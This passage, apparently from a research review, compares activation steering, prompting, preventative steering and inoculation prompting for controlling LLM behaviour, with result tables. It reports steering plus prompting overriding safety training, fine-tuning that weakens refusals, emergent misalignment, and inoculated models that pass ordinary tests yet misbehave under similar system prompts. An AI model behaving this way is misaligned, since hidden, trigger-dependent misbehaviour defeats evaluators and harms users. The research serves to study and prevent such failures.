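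Here $u$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is the average position of activations along $u$ when the instruction is present. If $\bar z$ is 5, a token whose activation is at 2 gets a push of 3, and a token already at 5 gets none.

In four small models, steering without a written instruction raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and adding steering clearly raised compliance further in two of the four. The vector made from an instruction to avoid a word promoted that word instead, presumably because the instruction contains it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore made a vector for including the word and subtracted it.

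Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the format test with trained vectors, including PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token. The figures in brackets are coherence ratings out of 100.

| Instructions followed | Prompt | Prompt and constant vector, one layer | Prompt and PSR, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% (84.6) | 78.9% (83.2) | 89.8% (82.2) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% (88.6) | 74.2% (87.1) | 83.2% (84.5) |
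| Mistral 7B | 61.8% (81.5) | 77.6% (77.3) | 85.5% (75.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% (94.8) | 91.5% (94.3) | 93.1% (94.6) |

On Gemma 2 9B, adding PSR removes about half of the remaining failures and barely lowers coherence. Mistral improves more but loses 6 points of coherence. Some of the loss comes from obeying such instructions at all, since Phi-3-mini's rating falls from 92.4 with no instruction to 84.6 with the prompt. By a rough calculation, the extra compliance explains nearly all of the further loss from adding PSR on Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B, but not on the other two models.

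On three of these models, the constant vector barely changed compliance on its own, but surprisingly, combining it with the prompt raised compliance 6 to 7 points above the prompt alone. Perhaps the prompt supplies details that the vector lacks, such as how many sections to write, and the vector strengthens the model's tendency to comply.

The vector and the prompt may strengthen each other's effect. Adding the vector raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 85.7% to 91.5% with a prompt, but only from 11.4% to 13.4% without one. If the vector always added the same amount to the log-odds of complying, compliance without a prompt would have reached about 19%. These figures are averages over 12 kinds of instruction, so this is only a hint.

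More steering isn't always better. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompt with constant vectors at every layer scored 85.2%, slightly below the prompt alone.

### Summaries with and without steering

Format instructions are easy to check, but most developers care more about tone and content. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed difference-in-means vectors and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5. For prompting, they added a phrase such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints" to the summary request.

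Prompting hardly affected the quality of news summaries but gave weaker control than steering vectors, at least in small models. When Llama 3.2 1B wrote the summaries, their average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a positive prompt, and 0.79 with a vector at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

Strong steering made models invent facts that suited the target, and even stronger steering made them repeat themselves. For example, one article was about Finnair, an airline criticised for its statements about flying over Ukraine. Llama 3.2 1B, steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers.

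In a smaller check, an LLM judge rated summaries from 0 to 1 at different strengths. The vector here pointed towards simpler language.

| Steering strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Adding a prompt lets the developer steer at a lower strength, which does less damage to the text. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 combined with the positive prompt raised sentiment to about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. At a given strength, the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone did. Braun and colleagues still conclude that the combination offers the best trade-off between control and quality, because it needs less strength.

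Combining the methods can also overcome safety training. In Llama 3.2 3B, toxicity rose sharply at moderate steering strengths only when the researchers combined a toxicity vector with a prompt for toxicity.

### A better combination or just a stronger push?

Unsurprisingly, two methods that steer a model in the same direction change its behavior more than one does. Combining them is worthwhile only if it does less damage than a stronger prompt or a stronger vector with the same effect.

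The summarisation study partly answers this for vectors, since the prompt replaced about two-thirds of the steering strength. It's less clear how much this helps preserve quality. When Braun and colleagues steered the sentiment of Llama 3.1 8B, the summaries stayed about equally close to human-written ones up to a strength of 1.5, so reducing the strength to 0.5 may improve quality little when steering sentiment.

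The study provides less evidence about stronger prompts, because it used only one wording for each direction. In SteerScope, a blunt one-sentence prompt had a stronger effect than a more careful prompt but reduced relevance, so a more forceful request for optimism might have matched the combination without any vector.

A fair test would compare the damage done by the best prompt a developer can find, a steering vector, and the two together, with the vector's strength set so that all three have the same effect on behaviour. Adding a random vector of the same length to the prompt would show whether the vector's direction matters. It would also help distinguish a real interaction between the prompt and the vector from the possibility that a model is easier to steer in general once a prompt has disrupted its usual behaviour.

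The best steering strength may also change during a reply. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) warns that emphasising an instruction by a fixed amount can degrade the text. Its method adjusts the strength at each step based on how plausible the resulting text is.

### Steering a model while training it

*Dialogue Action Tokens* combined training with internal control by training a planner on whole conversations to choose which vectors to give a frozen model. In 2024, Stickland and colleagues combined them differently, fine-tuning a model so that its answers to harmless requests stayed close to its unsteered answers even with a steering vector switched on. The vector could then make the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) with less harm to ordinary replies.

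*Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced preventative steering for developers who have to fine-tune on data that shows an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. The developer adds the vector for that trait during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the vector as a constant "dose" of the trait, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it.

A simplified example shows why this could work. Let $h$ be how far the model's activation lies along the trait's direction, starting at 0, and suppose the training data call for a value of 1. With a vector of size $\epsilon$ added, training minimises

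$$(h + \epsilon - 1)^2, \qquad \text{so } h \text{ moves to } 1-\epsilon$$

Without the vector, $h$ rises to 1 and the model acquires the trait. With $\epsilon = 1$, $h$ stays at 0. With $\epsilon = 2$, $h$ falls to −1, so the model has less of the trait than it started with once the vector is removed.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Shifting the Gradient* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers. Ordinary training moved the model's activations along the evil direction, and adding the vector during training moved them the opposite way. When the vector was removed after training, the activations were less far along the evil direction than in the original model.

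They also tested whether this push matters by forcing it to point away from the trait throughout training, without adding a vector. The model's evil score was 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. But deleting that part of the push during preventative steering only weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. The example therefore captures only part of the mechanism.

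The vector points towards the trait the developer wants to avoid, so a stronger combined push can't explain this protection. The protection also seems to depend on the vector's direction, since Grant and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

### How well preventative steering works

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering during training with steering afterwards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training cutoff. Accuracy on questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more, perhaps because training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned.

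They then chose the strength of each method so that hallucination returned to its original level:

| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Vector added during training, then removed | 79% |
| Vector subtracted when the model answers | 37% |

This comparison is convincing because both kinds of steering have the same effect on the target. Steering during training also preserved accuracy on MMLU, while steering after training lowered it substantially.

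Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got less protection in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination. At the highest steering strength they tried, hallucination scores were still between 70% and 95%. Part of the difference may be because they steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Their training data were also harder, because the examples demonstrated hallucination directly instead of teaching true facts.

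MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed large shifts in the models' willingness to answer harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have undone that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the rate in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

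### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021. If $C$ is the prompt and $x$ the user's request, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid C, x)\;\Vert\; p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. Minimising this KL divergence teaches the model to give the prompted reply without seeing the prompt. This saves the prompt's tokens in every conversation, but the developer can no longer change the behaviour by editing a sentence.

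A model that perfectly copied its prompted behavior would only match the prompt, so any improvement has to come from something else, such as training on only the best prompted replies. The character training by Maiya and colleagues included a form of context distillation and held up better than prompts, but it also used a stronger model's replies and further training. Training the small model only on its own prompted replies would show how much distillation contributes.

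### Naming the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting does almost the reverse. In the training examples, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction when the model is in use. Two teams published the idea under the same name in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model kept answering in English and learned to use capitals, though less reliably than without the instruction.

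They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A placebo prompt that closely resembled one of the working prompts but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection.

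Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user always proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praises it. A model trained this way also confirms wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on that kind of problem. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

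In most of their tests, prompts that brought out more of the behaviour before training gave better protection. Developers can use this to choose between prompts before training, although it wouldn't have caught every failure. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when someone asked them to.

A common explanation for inoculation is that the prompt already makes the bad behaviour more likely, so training needs to change the weights less. Grant and colleagues' measurements support this for prompts, which made the evil training answers easier for the model to predict. But at the strength they used, the steering vector made those answers harder to predict, so the two methods probably work differently.

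To compare the methods fairly, Grant and colleagues trained the model on evil answers written in capitals and chose strengths at which it picked up the harmless habit of writing in capitals to about the same degree.

| | Evil score out of 100 | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Vector during training | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Both methods therefore blocked about half of something the developer might have wanted the model to learn. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the evil answers but also stopped the capitals. The methods differed more when the model already had the trait. Compared with further training without protection, the vector lowered a strongly evil model's score by 61 points, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point.

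### When the behaviour comes back

The main failure of inoculation is that the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees something like the inoculation prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when given a system prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even if it was harmless or had the opposite meaning. This is worrying because most deployed models have a system prompt, and many of those prompts begin similarly.

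*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that marks bad behaviour with an invented token. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on risky advice, every prompt containing the token increased misbehaviour. The same prompts didn't have this effect before that training, which shows that the model wasn't just following a suggestive instruction. The model often still misbehaved when the researchers negated the prompt or replaced the token with an English synonym.

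Other ways of cleaning up training have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a code format. Inoculation may still be better than no protection, and Anthropic has used it in training its production models. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model wrote the training replies itself or when they included its reasoning.

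Researchers are testing several remedies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates only part of the training data, to narrow the range of prompts that bring the trait back. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) collects the inoculated model's replies without the prompt, then trains the model to give the same replies when the prompt is present.

Training with a vector instead of a prompt may also help, because there is then no training phrase for a later prompt to resemble. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four settings. When they restored the inoculation prompt, models trained with a vector showed less of the unwanted behaviour than models trained with the prompt in three settings, and about the same amount in the fourth. The evidence on misalignment is thin, since those tests used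 only eight questions and even the unprotected models gave misaligned answers less than 3% of the time. The results on sycophancy and choice of language are better evidence for the vector, because they don't rely on those questions.
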